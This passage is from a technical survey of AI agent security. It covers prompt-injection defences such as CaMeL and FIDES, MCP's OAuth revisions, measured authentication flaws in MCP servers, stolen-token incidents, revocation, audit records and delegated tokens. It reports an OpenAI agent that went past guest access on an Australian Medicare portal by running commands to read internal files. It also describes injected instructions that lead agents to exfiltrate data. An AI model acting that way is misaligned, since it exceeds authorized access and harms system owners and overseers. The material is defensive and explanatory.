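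Peters-Gill and colleagues found that labels can disappear when one agent calls another. In their example, a coordinating agent summarized job applications and passed the summary to a notification agent as part of an instruction. The notification agent treated the whole text as trusted, including an attacker's request to email the data to an outside address. The attack worked even though each agent used CaMeL correctly. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded with no defense, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels.

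The loss of utility may depend more on the design than these results suggest. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that task completion rose from 33.2 percent with a FIDES-style policy to 62.5 percent with one based on where each piece of data came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that a newer system, RANDORI, combined near-perfect security with the utility of an undefended agent. Some of the few attacks that still succeed against several systems occur in tasks where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. Labels can't resolve these cases because the user has given the document's author control.

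### Costs and missing labels

Label tracking also uses more computing. On 17 computer-use tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL cost $5.40 in model fees and FIDES cost $76.07. *CapLite* (2026), a defense for small models, matched CaMeL's utility at 5.5 times lower cost. It let through none of 13,935 attacks, while CaMeL let through 20.

Coarse labels can become useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. When labels list permitted readers, an agent that reads enough documents may produce an answer that nobody is allowed to see. More precise tracking would have to determine which documents influenced the answer. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) traces this influence through rewording and memory better than FIDES does, but its method works offline as an audit, so it can't stop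 a leak in progress.

FIDES also does not prevent indirect leaks. If the assistant emails a recruiter only when a salary exceeds some limit, the email's existence reveals something about the salary, whatever the message contains.

By 2026, developers could try these methods in products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's connector for AI tools can attach labels to the data it returns. These labels depend on the same permissions as a search filter, so an outdated or overly broad reader list produces a wrong label. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the Agent Framework treats that tool's data as trusted and public. If the tool then reads the salary review, the policy engine will let the assistant send it to anyone.

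## The Model Context Protocol adopts OAuth (2024 to 2026)

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external services such as document search, supplier lookup and payments. A service offers its tools through an MCP server, a program that lists the tools and runs them on request. The AI application contains an MCP client, which fetches the list, describes the tools to the model and sends the model's chosen calls to the server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software kits, a fourfold increase that year.

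Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the AI application starts them, and take any credentials from settings on that computer. Others run remotely and receive calls over HTTP. Anyone who finds a remote server's address can send it a request, so the server needs a way to restrict access. MCP uses OAuth for this, with the AI application as the client and the MCP server as the resource server.

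### Why MCP differs from an ordinary web login

When a website lets people log in with a Google account, its developers have registered the site with Google in advance and keep the client secret on their own server. MCP can't rely on advance registration or on a client secret kept on the developers' server.

Many MCP clients are desktop applications, code editors or command-line tools. Like phone applications, they run on machines their developers don't control, so they can't store a client secret securely and have to rely on PKCE.

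MCP clients and servers also often connect without any prior relationship. A website typically offers a few login providers, but an employee might connect an assistant to any of thousands of MCP servers, most of them run by operators who have never heard of that assistant. Registering every client with every server by hand would be impractical.

Finally, an MCP server is often a client of another service. A company might offer an MCP server that lets assistants work with an accounting service someone else runs. The server checks the assistant's token, but it needs a separate token to use the accounting service. The employee's approval has to cover both the assistant's connection to the MCP server and the server's connection to the accounting service.

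### What each revision fixed

The first MCP specification, published in November 2024, required no authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) traces this to MCP's origins as a tool for local use. A server that users start on their own computer already runs with their permissions, so a login would add little. But a remote server without authentication left its tools open to anyone on the internet.

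The March 2025 revision adopted OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. Clients had to use the authorization code flow with PKCE. In the revision's example (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the MCP server also acts as the authorization server. The revision also allowed a separate authorization server, which most companies would want because they already have a login server.

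In June 2025, the maintainers required each MCP server to publish protected resource metadata, a short document that names the authorization servers it accepts. This gave clients a standard way to find the right authorization server.

The same revision dealt with tokens used at the wrong service, which *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes as the most common exploit in production. MCP servers now had to refuse tokens meant for other services, as Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues already required of OAuth services in general. Clients had to name the intended MCP server in a `resource` parameter when they requested a token. They must send the parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it, in which case it has no effect.

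The November 2025 revision changed how clients identify themselves to an authorization server that doesn't already know them. Until then, the usual method was dynamic client registration, in which the assistant sends its name and redirect URIs to the authorization server, which creates a client identifier for it. This needs no administrator, but the server has to keep a record of every program that registers. It also has no evidence that a program calling itself "Invoice Assistant" is the real one.

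With a client ID metadata document, which the maintainers now preferred, the assistant's developers publish its description on their own website. The document's web address serves as the client identifier. For a desktop version of the invoice assistant, the document might be:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example.com/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Invoice Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
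  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorization server fetches the document, checks that `client_id` matches the document's address exactly, and accepts only the redirect URIs listed. These checks establish that the client's description comes from whoever controls `assistant.example.com`. An administrator can write rules about domains, such as accepting only clients from three known companies. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client can also use the same identifier at every authorization server that supports the method, without registering again.

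The document does much less to identify the program on the employee's laptop. The address `127.0.0.1` always refers to the computer the browser is running on, and any program there can listen for the authorization code. The November text, Model Context Protocol (2025), warns that an impostor can use this to pose as a legitimate client, whose real name then appears on the approval screen. It requires authorization servers to display the hostname of the redirect URI and recommends an extra warning for local addresses. These measures offer weak protection because the legitimate assistant also uses a local address. Dissanayaka points out more generally that the document identifies a client but does not authenticate a particular running instance of it.

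An authorization server that fetches an address supplied by a stranger could be led to an administration page inside its own private network. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends blocking private network addresses. It gives MCP clients the same advice, because they follow addresses sent by unknown MCP servers.

### The July 2026 revision

The current revision, dated July 28, 2026, deprecates dynamic client registration, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Existing software can keep using the method for at least twelve months, and it remains available for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents.

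In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Yoshiyuki Tabata goes through six smaller changes and finds no new authorization concepts in them. What they do, in this account, is make explicit which parties trust each other, and for what:

- A client must check that an authorization response names the authorization server it expected.
- A client must store its credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never try them at another.
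- A client that registers dynamically must state whether it is a web application or a native one. Some authorization servers otherwise assume a web application and reject a redirect to the user's own computer.
- The rules for finding metadata documents are clearer.
- Clients have instructions for requesting refresh tokens, which long tasks need.
- A client that needs more access asks for its earlier scopes again along with the new ones, so that it doesn't lose them.

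Checking the authorization server's name prevents the mix-up attack, which Fett and colleagues had described a decade earlier. The maintainers write in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that this kind of attack is more common in MCP, where one client deals with many servers. The protection is still incomplete because authorization servers should include their name but don't have to. If a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will, the client goes ahead without the check. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

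### One connection, from refusal to tool call

Suppose the company keeps its invoices with an outside file service that runs an MCP server at `files.example.net`. An employee asks the desktop assistant for Marlow Paper's latest invoice. The assistant has never contacted this server and has no token for it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the connection proceeds as follows:

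1. The assistant sends a request without a token, and the MCP server refuses it. The refusal gives the address of the server's metadata and, ideally, the scope that the request needs:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://files.example.net/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="files:read"
```

2. The assistant fetches the metadata, which lists one or more authorization servers. It chooses one, `login.example.net`.
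3. The assistant fetches that server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens. If the metadata doesn't mention PKCE, the assistant must stop here. Otherwise it records the authorization server's name for later comparison.
4. The assistant opens the employee's browser at the login address. The request contains the assistant's client identifier, the PKCE code challenge, the scope `files:read` and the `resource` parameter, which names the file service's MCP server.
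5. The authorization server fetches the assistant's metadata document and checks it. The employee logs in, sees the assistant's name and the hostname of its redirect URI, and approves the request.
6. The browser returns to the assistant with an authorization code and the authorization server's name. If the name differs from the recorded one, the assistant must discard the response. It may not even display an error message that came with it, since an attacker could have written the message.
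7. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token. It sends the PKCE verifier and repeats the `resource` parameter.
8. The assistant calls the tool with the token attached. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for this server, and returns the invoice.

The final call might look like this, with the token and some required metadata left out:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.net
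Authorization: Bearer ...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_document

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_document",
            "arguments": {"supplier": "Marlow Paper", "invoice": "1187"}}}
```

The employee takes part only in step 5. The earlier steps run without anyone entering an address or pasting in a secret, even though the two programs have never connected before.

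The assistant sends the token with every later call. If it tries to delete the invoice, the MCP server should answer with a second kind of refusal that names the missing scope, such as `files:write`. The assistant can then start a step-up, which is a new authorization request for both the old and new scopes. The MCP server may base the required scope on the details of the call, so a payment tool could require a special scope for payments above 1,000 euros.

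Step-up keeps the first grant small, but it relies on the employee to judge each increase. If text in an invoice led the model to attempt the deletion, the employee would still see a request from the genuine assistant through the usual login server. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth can show a grant is valid, but not "that the agent should have wanted it". Permissions also tend to grow because each new request includes the earlier scopes.

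MCP's list of underlying standards doesn't include Rich Authorization Requests. A payment tool therefore receives a token with a scope such as `payments` but no approved amount to compare with the amount in the call's arguments.

### State that passes through the model

Before July 2026, an MCP server could open a session and give the client an identifier to send with every later call. The current revision removes these sessions. A server that has to keep state between calls, such as a half-finished payment batch, now returns a handle in a tool's result. The model passes the handle back as an ordinary argument in the next call.

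The Model Context Protocol maintainers present this visibility as an advantage in the release announcement, because the model can pass a handle from one tool to another. But the handle is then in the model's context, where injected text could lead the model to reveal or replace it. A server that treated a handle as proof of identity would in effect give the model a credential, which Kasselman and colleagues rule out. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, servers must not do this and should tie each handle to the user named in the verified token.

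### How an MCP server becomes a confused deputy

Suppose the company's accounting service has no MCP server, and a small software firm offers one that connects to it. This connector accepts calls from many assistants, but it connects to the accounting service as a single client with a fixed identifier, whichever assistant made the call.

The employee connects the invoice assistant and approves the connector at the accounting service, which stores the approval in a browser cookie. Later another program registers with the connector, and someone tricks the employee into starting a login for it. The accounting service recognizes the connector and skips its approval screen. Unless the connector shows its own approval screen, that program gets access to the company's accounts, though the employee approved only the invoice assistant.

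The connector is in the position of Hardy's compiler, and the accounting service can't detect the mistake because it has no information that a second program is involved. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the connector to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding them to the other service. The consent page must name the client, list the access requested and show where the authorization code will be sent.

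Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later tool calls regardless of who is calling.

### Why a server may not pass the token on

MCP forbids the connector from forwarding the assistant's token to the accounting service, even though this would save the developers a second authorization flow.

Forwarding works only if the accounting service accepts a token that also works at the connector. Anyone who steals the token from one can then use it at the other, which the `resource` parameter was meant to prevent. The token may also go unchecked if each service relies on the other to check it. The logs become unreliable too, because the call appears to come from someone other than the connector that sent it.

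The connector must accept only tokens meant for itself, and it needs a separate token from the accounting service's authorization server. Anyone who steals the assistant's token therefore can't use it directly on the accounts. However, the second token identifies only the employee and the connector, so the accounting service's log of the payment still omits the assistant.

### Almost 8,000 servers on the open internet

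Zhou and colleagues ran the first large survey of how remote MCP servers authenticate their callers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
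|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55 percent is probably less serious than it looks, because MCP authorization is optional and a server that offers public information doesn't need it. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one exposed a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

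A static key is a fixed string that the server accepts until somebody changes it. It can be adequate for one person and one server. But it offers no standard way for a user to log in and approve a particular client, so it does little to show the payment service whom the assistant is acting for.

The survey misses servers on private networks and may miss those behind firewalls or content delivery networks. The shares therefore apply only to servers that these two search engines can find, and could be quite different for a large company's internal MCP servers.

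### Every tested OAuth server had a flaw

The researchers next tested 119 OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw. They used the VS Code editor's Copilot assistant as the client, examined its traffic with their own detection program and checked every alert by hand. They confirmed 325 of the 379 alerts as flaws and found at least one flaw in every server.

| Category | Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Anyone can register a client with any redirect URI | 114 |
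| Dynamic registration | The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Clients that can't keep a secret | The server accepts requests without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Clients that can't keep a secret | The approval screen doesn't show the redirect URI | 72 |
| Servers that are clients of another service | PKCE protects the first connection but not the second | 12 |
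| Servers that are clients of another service | An outsider can alter the return address stored in the request | 7 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server doesn't strictly check the redirect URI | 28 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | An authorization code works more than once | 6 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 |

(The rows add up to 335, ten more than the total that the paper reports.)

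Most of these flaws could help an attacker obtain someone else's authorization code. With the most common one, the authorization server sends the code to an address that the attacker registered. The victim still has to log in and approve the request, so the approval screen is an important safeguard, but 72 servers didn't show where the code would go. PKCE would normally make a stolen code useless, but a server that doesn't require PKCE loses this protection even if every honest client uses it. Thirty-nine servers had flaws from three or more categories.

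For ethical reasons, they stopped before taking over anyone's account and confirmed the full effect of an attack only in controlled settings. Nine of the flaws they reported received entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of those entries were for open registration.

### How far the result reaches

Registration flaws affected 115 of the 119 servers, or 96.6 percent. This can't be the rate among all OAuth servers, because the researchers tested only those that let clients register dynamically. Manual registration would have taken too much work per server. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, and the final sample came from these:

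| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
| Advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Duplicates removed | −387 |
| Needed no authentication after all | −32 |
| Registration address didn't work | −50 |
| Connection or execution failed | −207 |
| Strict company access controls | −316 |
| Responded without any action by the user | −7 |
| Tested | 119 |

After duplicates, servers with strict access controls were the largest group excluded, so the sample probably leans toward less protected servers. The open redirect rule that 114 servers shared is also close to the purpose of dynamic registration, since an unknown client must be able to specify where its authorization code is sent. Zhou and colleagues recommend that authorization servers accept only redirect addresses that match certain patterns, limit how fast clients can register, or move to metadata documents.

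Ordinary OAuth servers also have security weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues cite *OAuch* (2022), in which Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. A PKCE downgrade succeeded against 43 percent of the providers that supported PKCE, compared with 68 percent of the MCP servers. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but MCP servers seem to have the same kinds of weaknesses and to add another through open registration.

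Earlier surveys of MCP servers mostly examined published code and registry entries for problems other than static keys. Zhou and colleagues report that Hasan and colleagues (2025) found tool poisoning, harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description, in 5.5 percent of 1,899 servers. Li and Gao (2025) examined 67,057 registry entries and found that a substantial portion were at risk of hijacking. Neither result gives a share of static keys to compare with the 29 percent. A count of keys in source code would not be comparable either, because a repository may hold a program that nobody runs. Many published servers are also meant for local use, where they should take credentials from the computer's settings under MCP's rules.

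Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, before the current revision. Deprecating dynamic registration addresses the most common flaw they found, but only where operators switch dynamic registration off. Requiring clients to check a server's metadata for PKCE helps less, because a server can advertise PKCE and still accept requests without it.

### The missing user at the browser

The connection to the file service works because an employee is there to log in. The maintainers acknowledge in their August 2026 roadmap announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), that MCP authorization is built around a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are cloud agents working for users who aren't present. If an invoice arrives at midnight, nobody is there to approve a new connection. Developers often get around this with the credentials OAuth was supposed to replace. According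 to the updated roadmap of November 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

The maintainers plan to finish MCP's rules for DPoP, so that a stolen token is useless without its key. They also want a standard way for an agent to connect under its own identity or one a user has delegated to it. This would use workload identity federation, OAuth token exchange and an already stable extension that lets a company's login server approve connections centrally. The next revision of the specification is due on March 30, 2027.

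## Stolen tokens, revocation and audit (from 2025)

A refresh token lets an assistant keep working after its user has gone home, but a thief who copies the token can also keep using it. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens against customers of Salesloft, a sales software company whose Drift product runs AI chatbots on other companies' websites.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, the online system where they kept their sales and support records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, so a single theft gave the attacker access to many companies. Google's account of the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), traces the attacker's activity from August 8 to at least August 18.

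The attacker first counted each company's customers, sales opportunities, users and support cases. The attacker then fetched the records, limiting one query to 10,000 support cases, and searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues conclude that these credentials were the main target. Revoking Drift's tokens would not disable any of them.

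Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though the number that lost data may be lower. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, which ended this route into customers' data. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift that day but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention the token theft. A customer who read only that notice had little reason to replace the passwords in its support records. Google published its warning six days later.

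On August 28, Google confirmed that the attacker also had tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on August 9. Google revoked those tokens too and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

### What would have limited the damage

Key binding, through mutual TLS or DPoP, fits this case best. The attacker's calls came from rented cloud servers and from Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address, so the attacker was using the tokens away from Drift's machines. A key-bound token would have failed without Drift's private key. But if Drift had stored the key next to the tokens, the attacker could have copied both. Secure hardware that signs requests without releasing the key would have given better protection.

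The email thefts show the value of narrow grants. The attacker reached only a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, because each token worked only for an account connected to Drift. In Salesforce, however, the tokens allowed bulk queries across several record types. A chatbot that only looks up the customer it is talking to could work with much narrower access, although one that searches past cases for answers would need more.

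A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a token. The exposure window ends when the token expires or when revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. Suppose a thief copies a newly issued credential, and the company revokes it 12 days later, the time between the first known Drift activity and the August 20 revocation:

| Stolen credential | Revoked after 12 days | Never revoked |
|---|---|---|
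| Access token valid for an hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Refresh token valid for 90 days | 12 days | 90 days |
| Refresh token with no expiry | 12 days | No limit |

The first row applies only to a thief who has no refresh token. With one, the thief can keep requesting new access tokens for as long as the refresh token is valid. Some authorization servers therefore replace the refresh token each time a client uses it. If the thief and the real client both present the same old token, the server can detect the reuse and cut off access.

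A program can export thousands of records in an hour, so short token lifetimes do more to stop an attacker from returning than to prevent the first theft.

### The Medicare portal: an agent with no grant

In June 2026, an AI agent got into an Australian government system without a stolen token. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

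Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal automatically signed in any visitor as a guest, without requiring proof of identity, and that the portal's code directed visitors to this guest entrance. Some security researchers therefore doubted that the agent had hacked anything.

According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which later became public, the model went beyond guest access. It discovered that the server would run commands submitted through its public report page, and used this to read parts of internal program files and settings and to create a small test file. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorized to. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had reached any credentials,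 but iTnews's *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reported that it had.

OAuth could not have limited this agent because there was no token to narrow, bind to a key or revoke. The agent was not a registered client, and nobody had delegated access to it. Services Australia could have required a login, but that would have made public statistics harder to use.

Zero trust applies better because it also covers anonymous visitors. A guest should be able to run reports and do nothing else. But the flaw let a visitor send instructions through the interface that handled reports. A gateway that checked only the caller and the address might have let those instructions through, so the server's software had to enforce the limit. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* recommends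 reducing old technology and limiting the number of systems exposed to the internet.

Identity standards could have helped more on OpenAI's side. OpenAI could give each agent a workload identity and route its traffic through a policy enforcement point that blocks unapproved sites or suspicious requests. It could also have its agents sign their web requests, which would let Services Australia reliably identify the source of those requests in its own logs.

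Without such a signature, outsiders have to work out whose agent it was. Martin describes how Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records to link similar probing of other websites to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI. A signature would make attribution easier, but only if the operator chose to sign, and it would not repair the portal.

### How revocation reaches a service

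A service may keep accepting a token after it has been revoked, because many access tokens are signed documents that the service can check by itself. If the company's login server revokes the invoice assistant's one-hour token ten minutes after issuing it, a payment service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it for another 50 minutes.

Introspection, in which the payment service asks the authorization server about the token, closes this gap. For a revoked token, the answer can be as short as this:

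```json
{"active": false}
```

If the service checks the token with the authorization server before every call, a process called introspection, revocation takes effect almost immediately. This adds a request to each tool call, and an outage at the authorization server can stop every agent that depends on it. A service can reduce the load by saving the results for a few minutes, but a revoked token may keep working during that time.

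Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. At each renewal, the company can recheck the agent's software, configuration and environment, and refuse a new credential if something has changed. This works well against a stolen credential that the thief can't renew, but it does little about an agent misled by a forged invoice, because that agent still passes the checks.

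### One signal, from detection to a blocked payment

The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others of a security event without waiting for a request. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for changes that affect access, such as the end of a session. Kasselman and colleagues propose letting any participant subscribe, including the agent, its tools and the service that runs the model.

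Suppose the invoice assistant receives a one-hour payment token at 9:00. It has three supplier payments to make and completes the first.

1. At 9:10, the company's monitoring software detects someone using the assistant's document-store token from an unknown server. It alerts the login server.
2. The login server ends the assistant's session and stops issuing new tokens for it.
3. The login server sends a "session revoked" signal to every subscriber, including the payment service and the assistant's platform.
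4. The payment service verifies who sent the signal and finds the tokens that belong to the session. It marks them as unusable and deletes any saved decision to allow them.
5. At 9:11, the assistant calls the payment tool for the second supplier. Its token still has a valid signature and 49 minutes left, but the payment service refuses the call.
6. The assistant's program asks the login server for a new token, and the server refuses that too. The program should now stop the task. If it simply returned the error to the model, the model might look for another way to pay, such as the forgotten credentials NIST warns about.

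A milder signal can lead to reduced access rather than none. If the assistant's risk level rises, the payment service could block transfers but still let the assistant look up which payments went through. Kasselman and colleagues also allow a recipient of the signal to get a new token with tighter limits or run the policy decision again.

The signal only helps at services that subscribe and act on it. The proposal makes subscription optional and requires revocations to be enforced "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of minutes. A service that relies on signature checks and doesn't subscribe would accept the token until 10:00. The framework also doesn't detect theft by itself. In the Drift case, faster messages would have saved little time unless someone had noticed the attacker sooner.

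### What happens to the unfinished task

Revocation blocks later calls but does not undo earlier ones. In the example, the first supplier has been paid and the other two have not. If the assistant had planned to update the accounts after the third payment, the accounts now show all three invoices as unpaid. Anyone who restarts the task from the beginning could pay the first supplier twice.

OAuth and CAEP define no procedure for reversing or completing such a task, so the application has to provide one. The payment service can give each payment a unique reference and refuse a second payment with the same one. The assistant's platform can save a list of completed steps outside the model's context. Before resuming, the platform should get a new grant. It should also compare the list with the payment service's records, because a compromised assistant may have written false entries.

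A call already in progress is harder to handle. If the signal arrives after the payment service has checked the token but before it has moved the money, the service can still stop the transfer by checking again just before it commits. The second check seems worth the delay for a bank transfer, but probably not for a document search.

### What an audit record must hold

To investigate a wrong payment, an auditor has to tell the employee's actions from the assistant's. Kasselman and colleagues put the assistant's identifier in the token's `client_id` field and the employee's in `sub`. A delegated token can also name the assistant in an `act` claim. If a log keeps only `sub`, the assistant's actions look like the employee's.

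Names alone don't show what the employee agreed to, so the record also has to cover the steps that led to the payment. For Marlow Paper, it might contain the following:

| Event | Who acted | Details to record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The employee | The login and the wording of the request |
| Approval | The employee | The time, and the amount and account on the approval screen |
| Choice of tool | The assistant | The running instance, the model version and the documents in its context |
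| Payment call | The assistant, for the employee | Both identifiers, a token identifier, and the amount and account in the call |
| Decision | The payment service | Whether it allowed the call, and under which policy |
| Change of access | The login server | The signal, its cause and each service's response |

With these entries, an auditor could see that the employee approved 420 euros and the assistant requested 4,200. If the forged invoice changed the account number before the approval screen appeared, the approved and requested account numbers would match, and the auditor would need the third row to see where the number came from.

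The approval has to come from a reliable source. If the employee clicks "approve" in the assistant's own window, the only evidence of the click comes from the assistant's program, which could fake it if compromised. Kasselman and colleagues therefore do not accept such a click as authorization unless the authorization server ties it to a grant.

The logs also have to be kept where the agent can't change or delete them. The Drift attacker deleted the query jobs from Salesforce, but this didn't affect the logs, so companies could still look for the queries. Because the attacker was using Drift's own connection, companies couldn't tell the theft from normal use by looking for Drift's name in the logs. Larsen and colleagues had to publish other things to search for, namely network addresses and software names such as `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`, which an attacker can easily change.

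Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, so that later changes leave a trace. Tamper evidence doesn't reveal records that were never written. In November 2025, OpenAI moved part of its developer platform to a new service and set one configuration value incorrectly, causing some customers' audit events to disappear. A separate fault disrupted monitoring, and there was no alert for a drop in the number of events. OpenAI opened an incident in February 2026 after customers reported the problem. A company can catch such a failure sooner by comparing the number of calls a service handles with the number of audit records it produces.

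Complete records are of little use if nobody examines them. OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security warns other organizations to assume that they can't see such behavior in real time without dedicated monitoring.

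### The privacy objection

A record detailed enough to explain an agent's actions can also expose its user's private plans. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Visits to airline websites reveal some of this, but the instruction to the agent reveals all of it, as well as what the person is willing to let software decide.

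Flanagan accepts that there are good reasons to identify agents, such as deciding who is liable when an agent exceeds its budget, but she objects to giving every service the full task for the sake of traceability. The airline needs the passenger's name and payment, and perhaps the medical requirement, but not the reason for the trip. Any service that receives the full task could store it, sell it or lose it in a breach.

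Kasselman and colleagues recommend limiting what each party receives. Tokens should contain as little personal information as possible and work only at their intended service. Logs should contain a token's identifier or hash, never the full token. OpenID Connect also lets a login server give each client a different identifier for the same person, which makes it harder for two clients to match their records.

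Some of these protections move the privacy problem elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues recommend opaque tokens, which look like random text, when a service should see fewer details. The service then has to check the token with the authorization server, a process called introspection, which lets that server see when and where the person's agent is active. If a person uses one login provider for everything, hiding details from an airline this way would give that provider more information about them.

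Splitting the audit record is a better answer. The airline would keep the booking, the authority it relied on and a random reference, while the full request would stay with the user or the user's company. If something went wrong, an investigator could use the reference to match the two records. The reference should be different at each service, since a shared one would let the services link the steps of the task. Splitting the record protects the traveler from the airline but not from an employer that runs the agent, because the employer's own log would mention the job interview.

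## From impersonation to delegation (2020 to 2026)

Many agents still use the user's own token. South points out that services then often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them, so an auditor sees only the user's name.

Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to tell apart from their users, because they click through the same pages and never reach an interface that could require a separate credential. Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signing an agent's web requests, would identify the platform behind the agent but not what the user had allowed the agent to do.

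### The case for delegation

South argues for delegation instead. When the token names both the employee and the assistant, the payment service can treat them differently. For example, it could accept payments of up to 5,000 euros from the employee but only 1,000 from the assistant. The company could also revoke the assistant's access without affecting the employee's.

In October 2025, South judged that existing standards already worked well for one agent calling several tools inside one company while the user was present. Such a company has a single login server and one set of policies, so it can issue and check every token itself. South found the standards much weaker when an agent:

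- calls services that another organization controls
- keeps working after the user has left
- hands part of its task to another agent
- serves several people with different permissions

SPIFFE has a similar limit, because it relies on whoever controls the infrastructure to vouch for a process, and an outside company can't inspect that infrastructure.

Some older services accept only an API key, which can't identify both the user and the agent. South suggests placing a gateway in front of them that reads the delegated token and swaps it for the key. The older service's log would show only the key, so the gateway has to keep the record of who acted.

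### Token exchange, step by step

The usual way to get a delegated token is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which predates today's agents. Jones and colleagues designed it in 2020 partly for a service that receives a user's token and then has to call a second service. An assistant is often in this position. Suppose the employee works in a company portal, which calls the assistant with an access token meant for the assistant. The payment service must refuse that token, so the assistant trades it for another:

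1. The assistant authenticates to the authorization server, for instance with its SVID. If the server skipped this check, anyone who stole the employee's token could trade it for tokens to other services.
2. The assistant sends the employee's token as the `subject_token` and a token that identifies itself as the `actor_token`. It also names the payment service and the access it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this employee. The employee's token can help by including a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for the employee.
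4. The server applies its policy and issues a new token, possibly with less access than the assistant requested.
5. The assistant presents the new token to the payment service.

Decoded, the new token might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "exp": 1796461500,
  "sub": "employee-2291",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant"
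  },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "payment_initiation",
      "actions": ["initiate"],
      "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "420.00" },
      "creditorName": "Marlow Paper",
      "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02120300000000202051" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the employee, and the `sub` inside `act` (short for "actor") identifies the assistant. The payment details use the format from Rich Authorization Requests because token exchange defines only a `scope` for narrowing access.

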